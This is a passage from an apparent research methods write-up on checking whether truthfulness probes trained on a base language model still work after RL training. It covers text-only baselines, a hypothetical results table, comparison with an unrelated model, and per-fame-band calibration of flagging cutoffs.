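The frozen probe and the own probe each need their own wording floor, which is the score a classifier reaches from the text alone. The frozen probe's text classifier is trained on the same examples as the probe, then applied to the traces without retraining. The own probe's classifier is trained on traces, and its inputs include their length and the number of phrases like "but wait". Suppose the frozen probe scores 0.80 and the own probe 0.85. If both floors are 0.60, the frozen probe's margin over its floor is 80 percent of the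 own probe's margin. If both floors are 0.75, it is only half.

### What the results would mean

The next table lists some possible results when the model reads a claim after a trace, assuming that the base model's probe reached 0.86 without the trace and that both text classifiers score 0.60.

| Base weights, base probe | RL weights, base probe | RL weights, own probe | Most likely explanation |
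|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | The base model's probe still works |
| 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.85 | The trace disrupts the old probe, and training on traces repairs it |
| 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.85 | The weights have moved the direction |
| 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | The RL-trained model's states contain less of the signal in linear form |
| 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | The probes detect little beyond the wording |

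If RL training has changed the direction that the original probe reads, training a new probe on the RL-trained model would be enough. If the new probe also fails, the researcher should try other layers and more training data before concluding that the signal is gone. Meanwhile, she could run the RL-trained model's text through the base model and use the base model's probe, which still works on that text.

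Even if the probe transfers perfectly, that wouldn't show that it detects something only the RL-trained model represents. The base model reading the trace already provides one comparison, but it shares much of the RL-trained model's factual knowledge, so an unrelated model of similar size should also read the same claims, with its own probe. If all three models do equally well on people the unrelated model can't answer questions about, the useful information is in the text. If the base and RL-trained models both do better than the unrelated model, the advantage probably comes from knowledge they share. Only a lead for the RL-trained model over both others would point to something it alone represents, such as whether it recalled a birthplace or guessed.

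For a knowledge-boundary probe, the researcher would instead compare the probe's AUROC on labels from direct answers with its AUROC on labels from answers given after thinking. A much lower AUROC on the second set would suggest that the labels are out of date.

Finally, the researcher tests the cutoff separately from the ranking. She sets it on the base model so that it flags 10 percent of true claims, applies it unchanged to the RL-trained model, and then recalibrates it on labelled claims that she leaves out of the final test. She should check both cutoffs in every fame band, because a false alarm rate of 10 percent overall could mean 2 percent for the most famous fifth of people and 30 percent for the most obscure fifth, whose true birthplaces users would find hardest to confirm.
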